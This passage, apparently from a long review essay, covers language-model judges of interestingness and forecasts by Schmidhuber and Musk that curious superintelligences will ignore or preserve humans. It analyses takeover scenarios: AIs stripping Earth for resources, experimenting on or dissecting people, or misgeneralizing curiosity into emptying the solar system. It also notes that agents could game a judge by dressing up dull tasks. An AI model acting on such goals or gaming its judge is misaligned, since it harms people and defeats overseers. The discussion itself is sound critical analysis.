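In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had a language model write both the tasks and their simulated environments. The program keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed to learn. The language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive, proposes a new one, and writes code for the environment, the reward and a check for success. In a second prompt, the language model judges whether the new task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in the archive. If it is, the program trains an agent on it, starting from the agent that learned the most similar task. If the agent fails, the language model revises the task, for instance by removing obstacles.

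In one run with a simulated robot that could drive, turn and jump, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the model rejected one when given the second prompt. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. A longer run produced 200 tasks, but the researchers didn't train agents on them and assumed every task was solvable.

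Faldor and colleagues compared the system with a version whose prompts did not ask for interesting tasks. They called this version "Learning Progress Only", although it too relied on the language model, rather than a running measure of success, to propose tasks of suitable difficulty. The full system produced a greater variety of tasks and scored higher on a count of tasks that were new, solvable and interesting. But a language model judged which tasks were interesting, which gave the full system an advantage because it uses such a judge to select tasks. The measure of variety, based on how widely the task descriptions and code were spread, is better evidence, though it also includes differences that don't matter.

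Intelligent Go-Explore, which Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune published in 2024, uses a language model to judge what is interesting within a single environment. The original Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations the agent has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Its designers wrote the rules that determine which situations are promising. Intelligent Go-Explore instead uses a language model to choose which situations to keep, which to return to and what to try next. Lu and colleagues tested it on puzzles and text-based games. Because the language model also acts in the environment, the system searches for a solution without training an agent, and it does not use learning progress.

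### Ratings of mathematics problems

These systems assume that a language model's judgments of what is interesting resemble a person's. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, tested this on mathematics. They asked 63 people recruited online to think about competition problems for at least a minute each, then rate from 0 to 100 how interesting and how difficult each problem was. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems.

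The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the average human ratings. Ratings from one half of the human group accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings, so the best models predicted the average as well as a second group of people would. The estimate is rough because there were only 18 problems, and almost any judge would call one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", dull.

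The models did worse at reproducing how much people disagree. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points, on average, a model's ratings of a problem would have to shift to match the spread of the human ratings. The figure was 9.5 points between two halves of the human group, 12.4 for Mistral 7B, a small and fairly weak model, and more than 21 for GPT-5. Pooled ratings from several models were about as close to the human ratings as the two human halves were to each other, so the researchers recommend using more than one model as judge.

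Difficulty accounted for about 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings of interest, but for 90% or more in the reasoning models' ratings. A system like OMNI already controls for difficulty by measuring learning progress, so a judge that ranks tasks mostly by difficulty would add little of the human taste it was supposed to supply. The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also matched people's reasons only weakly.

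### Choosing between research proposals

Judging research is closer to what an open-ended learner would eventually have to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether language models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

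At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which a researcher with that confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that another expert would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

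The best of 19 language models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the worst with about 41%. If 19 judges guessed at random on each of the 92 pairs, the best would on average score about 60% and the worst about 40%, so these results are hard to distinguish from guessing. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, which suggests it wasn't just lucky. No other model improved consistently with more reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

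Some errors had nothing to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

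Tests in other fields give conflicting results about where models fall short. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than those he had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found roughly the reverse when they gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind in the concrete approaches.

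When people supply the problem, models can choose the next step very well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computation their experiments needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). TASTE and *IdeaTaste* measure agreement with people rather than results, so a model with better judgment than the experts could score badly on both. Such benchmarks can't detect taste that is better than people's, though a preference that depends on which proposal comes first is still a flaw.

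### What this learner can learn

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that language models have worked as judges in practice, but doubt the approach will generalize. OMNI's standard is in effect what a human would want to learn next, which may not suit a machine that learns differently and knows different things. They add that a language model has no special access to the limits of its own compression, so it can assess data from the outside but can't tell by introspection how much more it could learn from them. *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), an earlier version of their argument, describes the judge's standard as an "external social heuristic" and calls for models that can assess their own potential for insight.

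A person who has crossed a red bridge would see no point in practicing on the same bridge in blue. But a robot that learns from images may fail when the colors change, so Faldor and colleagues count variation in color as useful training. A language model that judges by human taste might reject the repetition this robot needs. Such a mistake is serious in OMNI, because labeling a task boring cuts its weight to a thousandth, however fast the agent is improving at it.

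The objection applies less to OMNI than to its successor, OMNI-EPIC. OMNI measures the agent's own success rates and uses the language model only to exclude tasks, so the agent practices a task often only if it is making progress on it. OMNI-EPIC relies on the language model to predict what its agents can learn and corrects the prediction only after an agent has failed.

A judge can also learn to estimate the learner's progress. In 2025, Gaven, Carta and colleagues built MAGELLAN, in which a language-model agent learns to predict its own success rate on each goal. It estimates its learning progress from how those predictions change over time. Because the agent relates goals by their meaning, practice on one also updates its estimate for similar goals it has not tried. MAGELLAN supplies some of the self-assessment that Herrmann and Schmidhuber want, though it forecasts success on tasks rather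 than bits saved. It also leaves the original problem unsolved, since an agent that followed accurate forecasts of progress would still choose the cutlery drawers.

Finally, Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that in fields where people have not yet developed intuitions, a language model may have no basis for telling a promising direction from a dead end, because nobody has written about either. Faldor and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a judge given a growing archive of discoveries could generalize well beyond human data, but they leave the question to future research.

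### Human taste as the aim

A designer can accept the objection in full and still use a language model as the judge. Someone who builds a household robot wants it to learn what people care about, even if it would learn faster from something else. A task that teaches the robot a great deal but interests nobody is a distraction for that purpose, so the judge should reject it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead want a system that improves itself without human guidance, and a human standard may limit such a system.

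The designer still has to decide whose taste to use. People differed widely in how interesting they found the same mathematics problems, and safety researchers at first agreed on proposals little more often than chance. A single verdict from one language model hides this disagreement. If thousands of agents relied on the same judge, its quirks would determine what all of them learned. An agent could also learn to exploit the judge, as it could the formulas the judge replaced, for instance by wording dull tasks so that they sound original.

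The comparison that matters for the universal value claim is between OMNI and the agent that followed learning progress alone. The language model made a difference because the researchers valued some kinds of progress more than others, and learning progress alone did not reflect that preference. OMNI's success is evidence for adding human preferences to a drive for progress, but it does not support valuing progress alone. OMNI has the same structure as Looks's proposal to weight data by importance, except that in OMNI the language model supplies the weights.

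A defender of compression progress can reply that human taste is a forecast of that progress. People may find repeating a task ten times boring because they expect to learn little from it, and interesting problems may be those that make many later ones easier. The Crafter results fit this reply, since the agent that avoided boring tasks learned more in total. If this reply is right, the language model only helped the agent predict where it would learn most, and did not add a separate value.

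The cutlery drawers are a harder case for the defender, because an agent can reliably keep making progress on them without end, and people still don't care about them. If bits saved on drawers count for less than bits saved on physics, something other than the number of bits must explain the difference. If they count equally, then a robot that learns enough drawers has achieved as much as a physicist, and it was a mistake to use OMNI's language model to steer agents away from such tasks.

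## Forecasts that curious superintelligences will ignore humans and leave for space

A superintelligence that followed its own curiosity, without human taste to guide it, might find people no more worth studying than ordinary objects. Schmidhuber expects something like this and considers it good news. For more than a decade, he has told audiences that curious machines will move to space, where most of the resources are, and leave humans largely alone. Musk also imagines a curious machine, but he expects it to keep humans because they are interesting.

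### Schmidhuber's statements since 2015

In March 2015, a Reddit user asked Schmidhuber about the threat from superintelligence. In his reply, which appears in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he guessed that there was "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans" if those systems were curious and pursued their own goals. But he hoped that their goals would seldom conflict with human goals. He argued that people mostly take an interest in those they can compete or collaborate with, so superintelligent AIs would be interested in one another, just as humans are interested in humans and not in ants. He added that humans kill only the few ants that invade their homes, and that all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people. He then imagined a robot civilization in the asteroid belt and asked why it should care about the surface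 of a planet whose oxygen makes many robots rust.

The following year, at the WIRED2016 conference, he added dates. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* quotes him as expecting trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and a colonized galaxy a few million years later, so its title is misleading. In June 2017, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he told the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva that AIs would cover the galaxy within only a few hundred thousand years, traveling by radio at the speed of light. Ships would first have to carry the receivers there. They would have to fly at a quarter of the speed of light to reach the far side of the Milky Way, about 75,000 light-years away, within 300,000 years.

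Schmidhuber gave different reasons for staying calm in two other interviews from 2017. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he repeated that AIs would care mostly about other AIs and said that being smarter than ants doesn't make people kill them. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said he wasn't worried because AI was the natural next step for mankind and people should be delighted to take part in it. That expresses approval of the outcome but gives no grounds for expecting humans to survive it. A December 2017 headline in The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, seemed to contradict the comparison with ants.

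Schmidhuber connected the two claims in a later conversation with Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Juergen Schmidhuber*). He said AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilization, and will want to understand both completely. Then they will lose interest, as anyone does in things they understand. He called the result "some sort of protection through lack of interest". He expected trillions of different kinds of AI to compete in niches that appear and vanish quickly, and he thought it inconceivable that they would not expand.

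Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, described a near future centered on humans, followed by an expansion that humans cannot join. The episode description for a January 2025 interview, Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), summarizes him as arguing that AI scientists will be motivated to protect life because their own origins fascinate them. This argument gives the machines a reason to look after people, while the earlier forecast was only that they would have no reason to bother them.

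### The argument in steps

Put together, the statements amount to this argument:

1. Advanced AIs will be curious, and their curiosity will largely determine what they do.
2. They will study life and human civilization until they understand them, and then lose interest.
3. From then on, they will care mostly about other AIs.
4. Nearly all the matter and energy they could use is in space.
5. Therefore, they will mostly leave humans alone.

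The conclusion also requires that an AI with no interest in humans have no other reason to do things that would kill them, an assumption Schmidhuber doesn't state.

### Curiosity as a means and as the main goal

Schmidhuber had earlier argued that any general problem solver will find curiosity useful. In the 2024 talk, he added that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will never become as smart as those that have it. In both arguments, curiosity is valuable as a means to solving problems. He also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that evolution weeded out people who were too curious, which suggests that even in humans curiosity is subordinate to survival.

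An AI that is curious only as a means to some other goal will study whatever serves that goal, and how it treats humans will depend on the goal too. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a reply to Musk's proposal, similarly argues that people mostly want the truth because it helps them predict things and get what they want. An AI whose goal is to make money for a company will stay where it can make money, rather than leave for the asteroid belt once it has understood its customers.

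No evidence shows that training produces AIs with curiosity as their main goal. Developers reward language models for completing tasks and following instructions, and they keep any curiosity bonus small.

Schmidhuber's prediction that people will give AIs many conflicting goals also weakens the premise. When a Reddit user asked in 2015 whether he still expected this, he did not retract it. According to FastML, he answered that the biggest threat to humans would come from other humans, because similar goals lead to conflict. But if people choose the goals, some AIs will pursue human ones such as wealth or territory, and by his reasoning those AIs would be the most likely to clash with people.

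### Fascination followed by boredom

The prediction that curious AIs will get bored with humans has the best support, at least for AIs that are driven by compression progress. The theory implies this boredom, and when Kim and colleagues rewarded an agent for learning progress, it turned away from moving balls once it could predict them.

Humans differ from those balls because they keep doing new things. A new novel or religion could give the AI something further to learn, but only if it contains a regularity that the AI hasn't already found in earlier ones. The AI will also compare the reward for learning it with what it could get elsewhere. Human culture also changes slowly relative to computer speeds. If an AI thought a million times as fast as a person, one day of human history would have to occupy it for the equivalent of about 2,700 years.

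The greater danger may come earlier, while the AI is still fascinated by humans. To understand animals completely, biologists breed them, withhold food from them, damage their genes and cut them open, because interventions reveal causes that observation leaves uncertain. Schmidhuber's reward formula measures the bits saved and has no term for what happens to the subject.

Curiosity gives an AI some reason to preserve whatever it still expects to learn from. This may be what Schmidhuber had in mind in 2025 when he spoke of protecting life. But curiosity gives the AI reason to preserve only as much as it needs to study, and a few thousand people, or detailed scans of them, might be enough for most questions. The AI would also lose this reason once it stopped learning from people, which Schmidhuber predicts will happen. His forecast therefore relies on the AI's interest to keep people safe at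 first, although that interest also gives it a motive to experiment on them, and on its indifference to keep them safe afterwards.

### Interest in other AIs

Schmidhuber's examples of politicians who watch politicians and frogs that watch frogs depend on shared goals, but his theory of curiosity makes interest depend on what the observer can still learn. An exact copy of an AI would share all its goals and be a perfect collaborator, yet the AI could encode everything about the copy by referring to itself, so the copy would be as dull as a dark room. Other AIs would remain interesting only if they kept changing in ways an observer could learn to predict. This seems plausible among trillions of competing kinds of AI, so the premise may be right even though the examples don't establish it.

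When AIs compete, any land and metals that one leaves untouched on Earth remain available to its rivals. If there are a trillion kinds of AI and only one kind in a billion finds a use for the Earth, a thousand kinds still do. The forecast has to hold for every kind strong enough to act, but Schmidhuber's argument concerns only the typical AI. A defender could reply that a few kinds might also want to guard the Earth, and might win. But humans would then owe their safety to AIs that cared about them, rather than to the general lack of interest that the forecast relies on.

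### What the comparison with ants implies

People rarely set out to kill ants, but they destroy colonies when they plow a field or build a house. Few builders check for nests first, because they have no interest in ants, so in this case their indifference causes the harm. Schmidhuber partly concedes this when he makes an exception for ants that invade homes, since humans decide where to build the homes.

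Ants have survived human indifference for reasons that may not apply to people. They live almost everywhere, breed quickly and, most importantly, need roughly the same air, temperature and plant life as humans do. People have to keep the planet habitable for themselves, and ants benefit. Machines do not need those conditions, and Schmidhuber says oxygen is a nuisance to many robots. AIs could have a reason to remove it to protect their equipment, whereas humans have never had a reason to remove the oxygen that ants need. Large animals are a less comforting comparison, because people have driven many of them to extinction by hunting them or clearing their habitat, usually without wanting the species to disappear.

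The total weight of ants is also a poor measure of how well they fare, because it can stay the same while people destroy millions of colonies. A similar outcome for humanity could include enormous losses.

The survivors would also have little say. StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* quotes Schmidhuber as saying that anyone who remains human "for nostalgic reasons" will not be "a major decision maker". If an AI construction project reached the places where people live, the residents could not stop it and would depend on the builders' willingness to go around them.

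### Resources in space and a little sunlight

Schmidhuber is right about the energy. The Earth blocks a disk of sunlight with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius of 6,371 km. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance of 149.6 million km. The Earth's share is therefore

R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion. This agrees with the figure of 2 billion he gave the Lex Fridman Podcast.

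Matter is distributed differently. The Earth has about half the mass of the four inner planets, while the whole asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass. Robots in space might well start with asteroids, whose weak gravity makes them easier to mine for use there. But a civilization that kept expanding would eventually run out of asteroids, and the Earth would then be one of the largest stores of rock and metal nearby.

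In September 2026, Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) announced that Schmidhuber was joining the Tokyo company as chief scientific adviser. He wrote at the time that full self-improvement would require hardware that improves itself in the physical world. The first such hardware will be on Earth. AIs would need mines, factories and power stations here before they could build any in the asteroid belt, so their demands on the planet could grow a great deal before they left.

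Yudkowsky attacked the argument from abundance in a 2024 essay, "The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight". He imagines AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors and could leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, which was about $170 billion, is $77. A stranger who asks Arnault for $77 can't count on getting it just because he would hardly notice the loss. In the same way, vast resources elsewhere make sparing the Earth a tiny loss for an AI but don't give it any reason to do so.

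In the essay, Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that AIs would keep humans as trading partners. By the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky answers that this law did not keep horses from being sent to glue factories. He argues that it compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the weaker party's land and using it more productively.

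Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that the essay refutes only this hope of trade and leaves open other reasons why AIs might spare people. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, has argued that an AI might care about humans very slightly, and that this could be enough because keeping them alive would take so few resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly twenty times humanity's current power use. An AI that devoted a trillionth of its energy to human welfare could feed and house everyone, though not by letting natural sunlight fall on the whole Earth.

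These replies don't help Schmidhuber much. An AI would give up even a little sunlight to spare humans only if it cared about them at least a little, and he forecasts that the AIs will have no interest in humans at all. Sparing humans may also require more than giving up sunlight. Humans left to themselves could build another superintelligence, and an AI that wanted no new rivals would have to keep watching them or remove them.

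### Musk's opposite conclusion

In April 2023, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because they are an interesting part of it. When he introduced xAI that July, he called for a "maximally curious" AI and said that the Earth was vastly more interesting than Mars, in remarks quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would require deciding whose morality to use. In 2026, he told Patel that understanding the universe requires spreading consciousness. If so, an AI that wants to understand the universe has a reason to keep minds in existence, but those minds could be copies of itself.

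The comparison with Mars shows at most that a curious AI would rather study a planet with people than one without. The AI would actually be choosing between people and whatever else it could make from the same matter, including experiments designed to teach it as much as possible. Yudkowsky's encryption device is an extreme example of such an experiment.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects to Musk's plan partly because he thinks a maximally curious AI would be dangerous. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he observes, but the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they returned to less pleasant experiments. Alexander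 also doubts that keeping society intact is the most efficient way to study humans. An AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and run simulations from then on. It might also be interested in strange things, and grow fingers in vats if fingerprints turned out to be the most complex thing about people.

The other objection is that nobody knows how to build such an AI. If developers reward every action that looks curious, several different goals would produce the same actions during training. In Alexander's example, the AI learns to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on atoms that interest humans. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons, so it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because it can be completely certain about an empty place. Alexander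 grants that developers face this difficulty with any goal. But an AI trained to follow orders can do useful work today, so its developers get years of practice before the stakes become high. Its owner could also order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI built to be maximally curious would not have to stop.

Musk's defenders could answer that an AI that could not yet simulate a society would learn more by leaving one intact, since dissection reveals little about how a language changes or a market crashes. This is a reasonable argument, but it holds only until the simulations are good enough. Alexander doesn't show that any of his scenarios is likely, but he doesn't have to, because Musk offers curiosity as a safety plan, and a safety plan has to rule such outcomes out. Alexander admires the goal of understanding the universe and objects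 only to making it the whole strategy.

Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity counts against Musk's forecast that an AI will keep humans because they are interesting, since an AI that loses interest in whatever it understands won't keep them for that reason indefinitely. But if an AI does find humans fascinating, as Musk assumes, it has a reason to interfere with them, which makes Schmidhuber's forecast that it will ignore them less likely.

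### Observations that would bear on the forecasts

Researchers could test parts of both forecasts with curious agents in simulated worlds. The agent in Kim's experiment could only turn its head, so it had no opportunity to harm what it watched. A more informative experiment would let an agent dig and build in a world with simulated creatures. Some of the material it needs would lie under the creatures' habitat, and the rest would be farther away. If the agent kept the creatures intact while it was learning from them, that would support Musk's view of interest. If it stopped learning, moved to the distant material and left the habitat alone, that would support Schmidhuber. If it dug through the habitat because the material there was closer, that would be evidence against both. Researchers could vary the distance to measure how far the agent would travel before it disturbed the creatures instead.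 Results from a small agent might not carry over to a superintelligence, but they would show whether boredom alone leads to restraint.

The premise that advanced AIs will be driven by curiosity is easier to examine, because capable models already exist. Developers could give a model spare computing time with no instructions and record whether it investigates anything. They could then make it give up part of its task reward whenever it chose to learn something. A model that never made this trade would value learning only as a means to other goals. One that often made it would fit the premise better, but Alexander's atom-counting AI would pass the same test, so the developers would also need a way to inspect the goal behind the behavior.

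Astronomy could in principle provide the most direct evidence. Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that as a boy he wondered whether the voids between galaxy clusters were full of AI civilizations that used up all the starlight. He gave up the idea when he learned that gravity explains the voids, and later rejected a similar idea about dark matter. He now thinks it plausible that humans are the first civilization within a few hundred million light-years, which would leave no earlier case nearby to learn from. If astronomers found a star surrounded by solar collectors, with a gap that let sunlight reach a living planet, they would have an example of machines that expanded and spared a biosphere. A dismantled planet beside such a star would suggest the opposite.

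## Ethical arguments for and against valuing compression progress for its own sake

Even if curious machines spread through the galaxy and learned almost everything about it, people could still question whether their learning was worth anything. Philosophers call something intrinsically good if it is good in itself, as many people think happiness is, and not only for what it leads to, as money is. A defender of compression progress can claim just that it is one intrinsic good among several. The stronger, universal value claim is that it is the only intrinsic good, or the one that every advanced mind should maximize.

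### Knowledge as an intrinsic good

The British philosopher W. D. Ross counted four things as intrinsically good: virtue, knowledge, innocent pleasure, and happiness in proportion to merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he ranked knowledge below virtue but above pleasure. To show that virtue is good in itself, he imagined two worlds with the same amount of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other of vicious ones. The same test works for knowledge. Suppose the people in two worlds are equally happy and kind, but in one they know why eclipses happen and in the other they have only a list of dates. Anyone who thinks the first world is better values knowledge for its own sake.

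Hurka (2024), in *2023 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, defends the same view, which he traces to Plato and Aristotle. He appeals to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users the feeling of doing any activity they choose. Life in the machine could be as pleasant as they like, but Hurka thinks it falls short, mainly because they have false beliefs about the world and don't achieve any of the things they seem to achieve.

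Ross held that general principles are worth more than isolated facts, and Hurka turns this into a simple measure. Each truth a person knows counts for one unit, plus one more for every other truth it has helped that person explain. Seven unconnected facts are worth 7 units. If one of the seven explains the other six, the total is 6 + 7 = 13. If it explains two of them, and each of those explains two more, the total is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17, because the first truth indirectly helps explain the last four. Hurka attaches no importance to the exact numbers.

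Compression offers a reason for this preference. A mind that can derive six facts from one principle needs fewer bits, because it only has to store the principle and the derivations. The same reasoning applies to Hurka's view that precise knowledge is better than vague knowledge. Recording the acceleration of falling objects to within a tenth of a meter per second squared takes about 5 more bits than recording only that it is between 8 and 12. But the more precise figure saves about 5 bits on every accurate measurement, so it reduces the total from the second measurement on. Hurka's measure and code length can still differ. Hurka gives 17 units to the structure with a middle layer and 13 to the one without, while the code may be equally short for both, because the top principle is enough to derive everything else.

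However, knowledge is a state, whereas compression progress is a change, so it is closer to Hurka's second intrinsic good, achievement. Getting a golf ball into a hole is a trivial goal, yet people admire those who master the game, so the value must lie in how they reach the goal. The scientists who confirmed that the Higgs boson exists gained knowledge, but they also did something extremely difficult, which Hurka counts as a further good. Discovery can therefore be valuable even if nobody ever finds a use for the result. Ross also moved in this direction in his later work, where he valued intellectual activity rather than the possession of knowledge.

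Another attraction of compression progress is that it is defined without reference to a human body or culture. Someone who values pleasure has to find out whether an octopus or an alien feels any. Measuring compression progress would in principle require only knowing what a creature has observed and how it encodes those observations, so a single scale could apply to any mind.

In 2017, Schmidhuber told Deutsche Telekom that by building AI, people were helping the universe take its next great step toward higher complexity, and that it might not be desirable for humans to remain the summit of creation. He can't mean Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for noise. If he means organized structure, a more complex universe would offer more to discover, and so more opportunity for compression progress. But a process isn't good just because it produces more structure. The malaria parasite, for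 example, has an intricate life cycle, but few people think this improves the world.

### The argument from survival

In 2011, Schmidhuber gave a different account of value. He forecast that AIs would have many conflicting goals, and he expected physics and the available resources to decide which goals helped AIs to multiply. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he then asked which values are good and answered, "The survivors will define this in hindsight, since only survivors promote their values."

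This is plausible as a prediction. If AIs with one goal outcompete the rest, later minds will mostly have that goal and may well call it good. But "define" can mean either that the survivors decide how people use the word "good" or that they decide what is good. The argument supports only the first meaning, which would not settle an ethical question. If a dictator killed everyone who opposed him and raised the next generation to praise him for it, the survivors would say that the killings were good. Anyone who thinks the survivors would be wrong has rejected the idea that survival determines what is good.

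Schmidhuber could reply that there are no facts about value beyond what minds actually value, but this view, which many philosophers hold in some version, doesn't support the claim that compression progress is a universal value. If value depends on minds, compression progress isn't good for a mind that doesn't care about it, and humans have as much right to promote their own values now as the survivors will have later. The argument is also no use to anyone who has to choose an AI's goal today, because the survivors haven't yet been determined.

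It is also unclear whether the minds that survive competition would be curious. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) rejects the common argument that boredom must be a universal value because any mind that doesn't tire of repetition will stop learning and lose out. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and explores exactly as much as that goal requires. At first it puts a great deal of effort into finding better methods. As further searching yields less, it spends more and more of its time repeating the best method it has found. Evolution gave humans a taste for novelty because exploring helped their ancestors, but people now want novelty for its own sake, and a different kind of mind might not.

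Competition could keep the paperclip maker learning, since its rivals would keep changing the conditions it faces. That would make it behave more like a curious agent. But it would still value learning only as a means, and it would stop learning if it defeated its last rival.

### Trivial patterns

Some knowledge seems hardly worth having. Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa's example of a patient in a dentist's waiting room with nothing to read but the telephone book. The book is full of truths, yet the patient has no reason to memorize them. Valuing compression progress correctly implies that memorizing them is worth little, because telephone numbers have almost no pattern and learning them saves almost no bits.

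Valuing compression progress for its own sake gives the wrong answer when something trivial has a pattern, and it can even rank that pattern above a law of nature. Suppose a robot photographs every wall in a large hotel, which takes a billion bits to store, and then notices that the wallpaper repeats. This saves 900 million bits. An astronomer's records of the planets take up 100 million bits, and the law of gravity saves 60 million of them. The robot's discovery is then worth 15 times as much as the astronomer's, measured by bits saved.

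Treanor offers the defender a promising reply. Critics often argue that inquiry can't aim simply at truth, because it doesn't aim at every truth equally. He answers that gold miners want only gold, yet they prefer great veins to specks of dust because a vein contains more of it. Similarly, a person learns more by learning that electrons exist than by learning that a shirt has an even number of threads. Counting truths misses this difference. It also implies that nobody ever becomes less ignorant, since adults and children are both ignorant of infinitely many truths. A defender of compression progress could say that learning the wallpaper pattern likewise brings only a little understanding.

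But bits were supposed to measure how much a mind has learned, and by that measure the wallpaper is a very rich source of learning. A defender who uses Treanor's reply has to adopt another measure. Treanor suggests the similarity between the world and a person's knowledge of it, though he admits that philosophers don't understand similarity well.

The defender could instead count the bits a rule would save on everything it applies to, whether or not anyone has observed it. Gravity would then score far higher than the wallpaper, because it applies to every planet. But the value of a discovery would depend on far more than the observer's own data, on which Schmidhuber based his theory. This reply also gives too much weight to scope. Hurka points out that if the value of a truth grew in proportion to how much of the world it covers, a scientific law would be worth vastly more than any particular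 fact. He therefore thinks that each increase in scope must add less value than the last, up to some limit. He also sees great value in some narrow knowledge. Biologists who study a single turtle pond north of Toronto may understand in detail how the water temperature affects each species there, and that understanding connects many facts even though it covers very little of the universe.

The defender could also borrow Hurka's reply to a different objection, that anyone who knows one truth also knows infinitely many others that follow trivially from it. Hurka divides truths into kinds, and says that further truths of the same kind add either no value or an amount that falls rapidly toward zero. If the defender treats patterns the same way, a thousand wallpapers are worth little more than one. Hurka acknowledges that the division isn't found in nature and reflects a judgment about which variety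 is worth having. The defender would get more sensible verdicts, but only by relying on the same sort of outside judgment as Looks's weights.

### Informative cruelty

Suppose a researcher wants to know how children respond to losing their parents. She can interview a thousand orphans and save 9 million bits on her records, or take a thousand children away from their parents and save 10 million, because she can control the timing. If compression progress is the only good, the second study is better, because it saves more bits and the children's misery counts only as data.

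A defender could accept this verdict, but would then have to say that a universe in which every mind is in agony and learning quickly is close to ideal. Few people who are drawn to curiosity as a value will accept that conclusion.

A more natural reply is to count suffering as an evil that the progress has to outweigh. Hurka's measure of achievement ignores whether a goal is good, so he considers this reply when he discusses a torturer who carries out a complicated plan. He hopes that the evil outweighs the achievement but grants that this is hard to guarantee. The difficulty is worse for compression progress, because the defender needs an exchange rate between bits and pain, and whatever the rate, enough information will justify the cruelty.

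Hurka's other option is to say that an evil goal cancels the value of achieving it. By analogy, bits gained through cruelty would have no value. This rules out the trade, but it makes a discovery's value depend on how the researcher obtained it, so two people who learn the same thing from the same records may gain different amounts of value.

A third reply could draw on Ross's view that the duty not to harm others is weightier than the duty to produce as much good as possible. On this view, the researcher ought not to do her second study even if it would produce more of something good. This seems to be the defender's best answer, because it doesn't deny the value of learning. But compression progress then no longer determines what anyone should do, so it can't be the one thing that an AI should maximize.

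### Ignorance and the end of discovery

A mind that already understands a subject can't make further progress in it. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two people, who are alike in every way except that one already knows physics and the other is about to learn it. If only future progress matters, the rescuer should save the second person because that person doesn't yet know physics.

Hurka discusses a similar problem for the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who thinks that the value of an achievement comes from the effort it takes. On her view, there is no value in a virtuoso's effortless performance of a piece that few other violinists can play. Hurka objects that the virtuoso would then do better to give up the violin and struggle with a new skill, which he should also drop once he has mastered it. Similarly, if only progress has value, there is none in a physicist looking at a rainbow and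 understanding it when she learned how rainbows work years ago, and she would do better to study something new.

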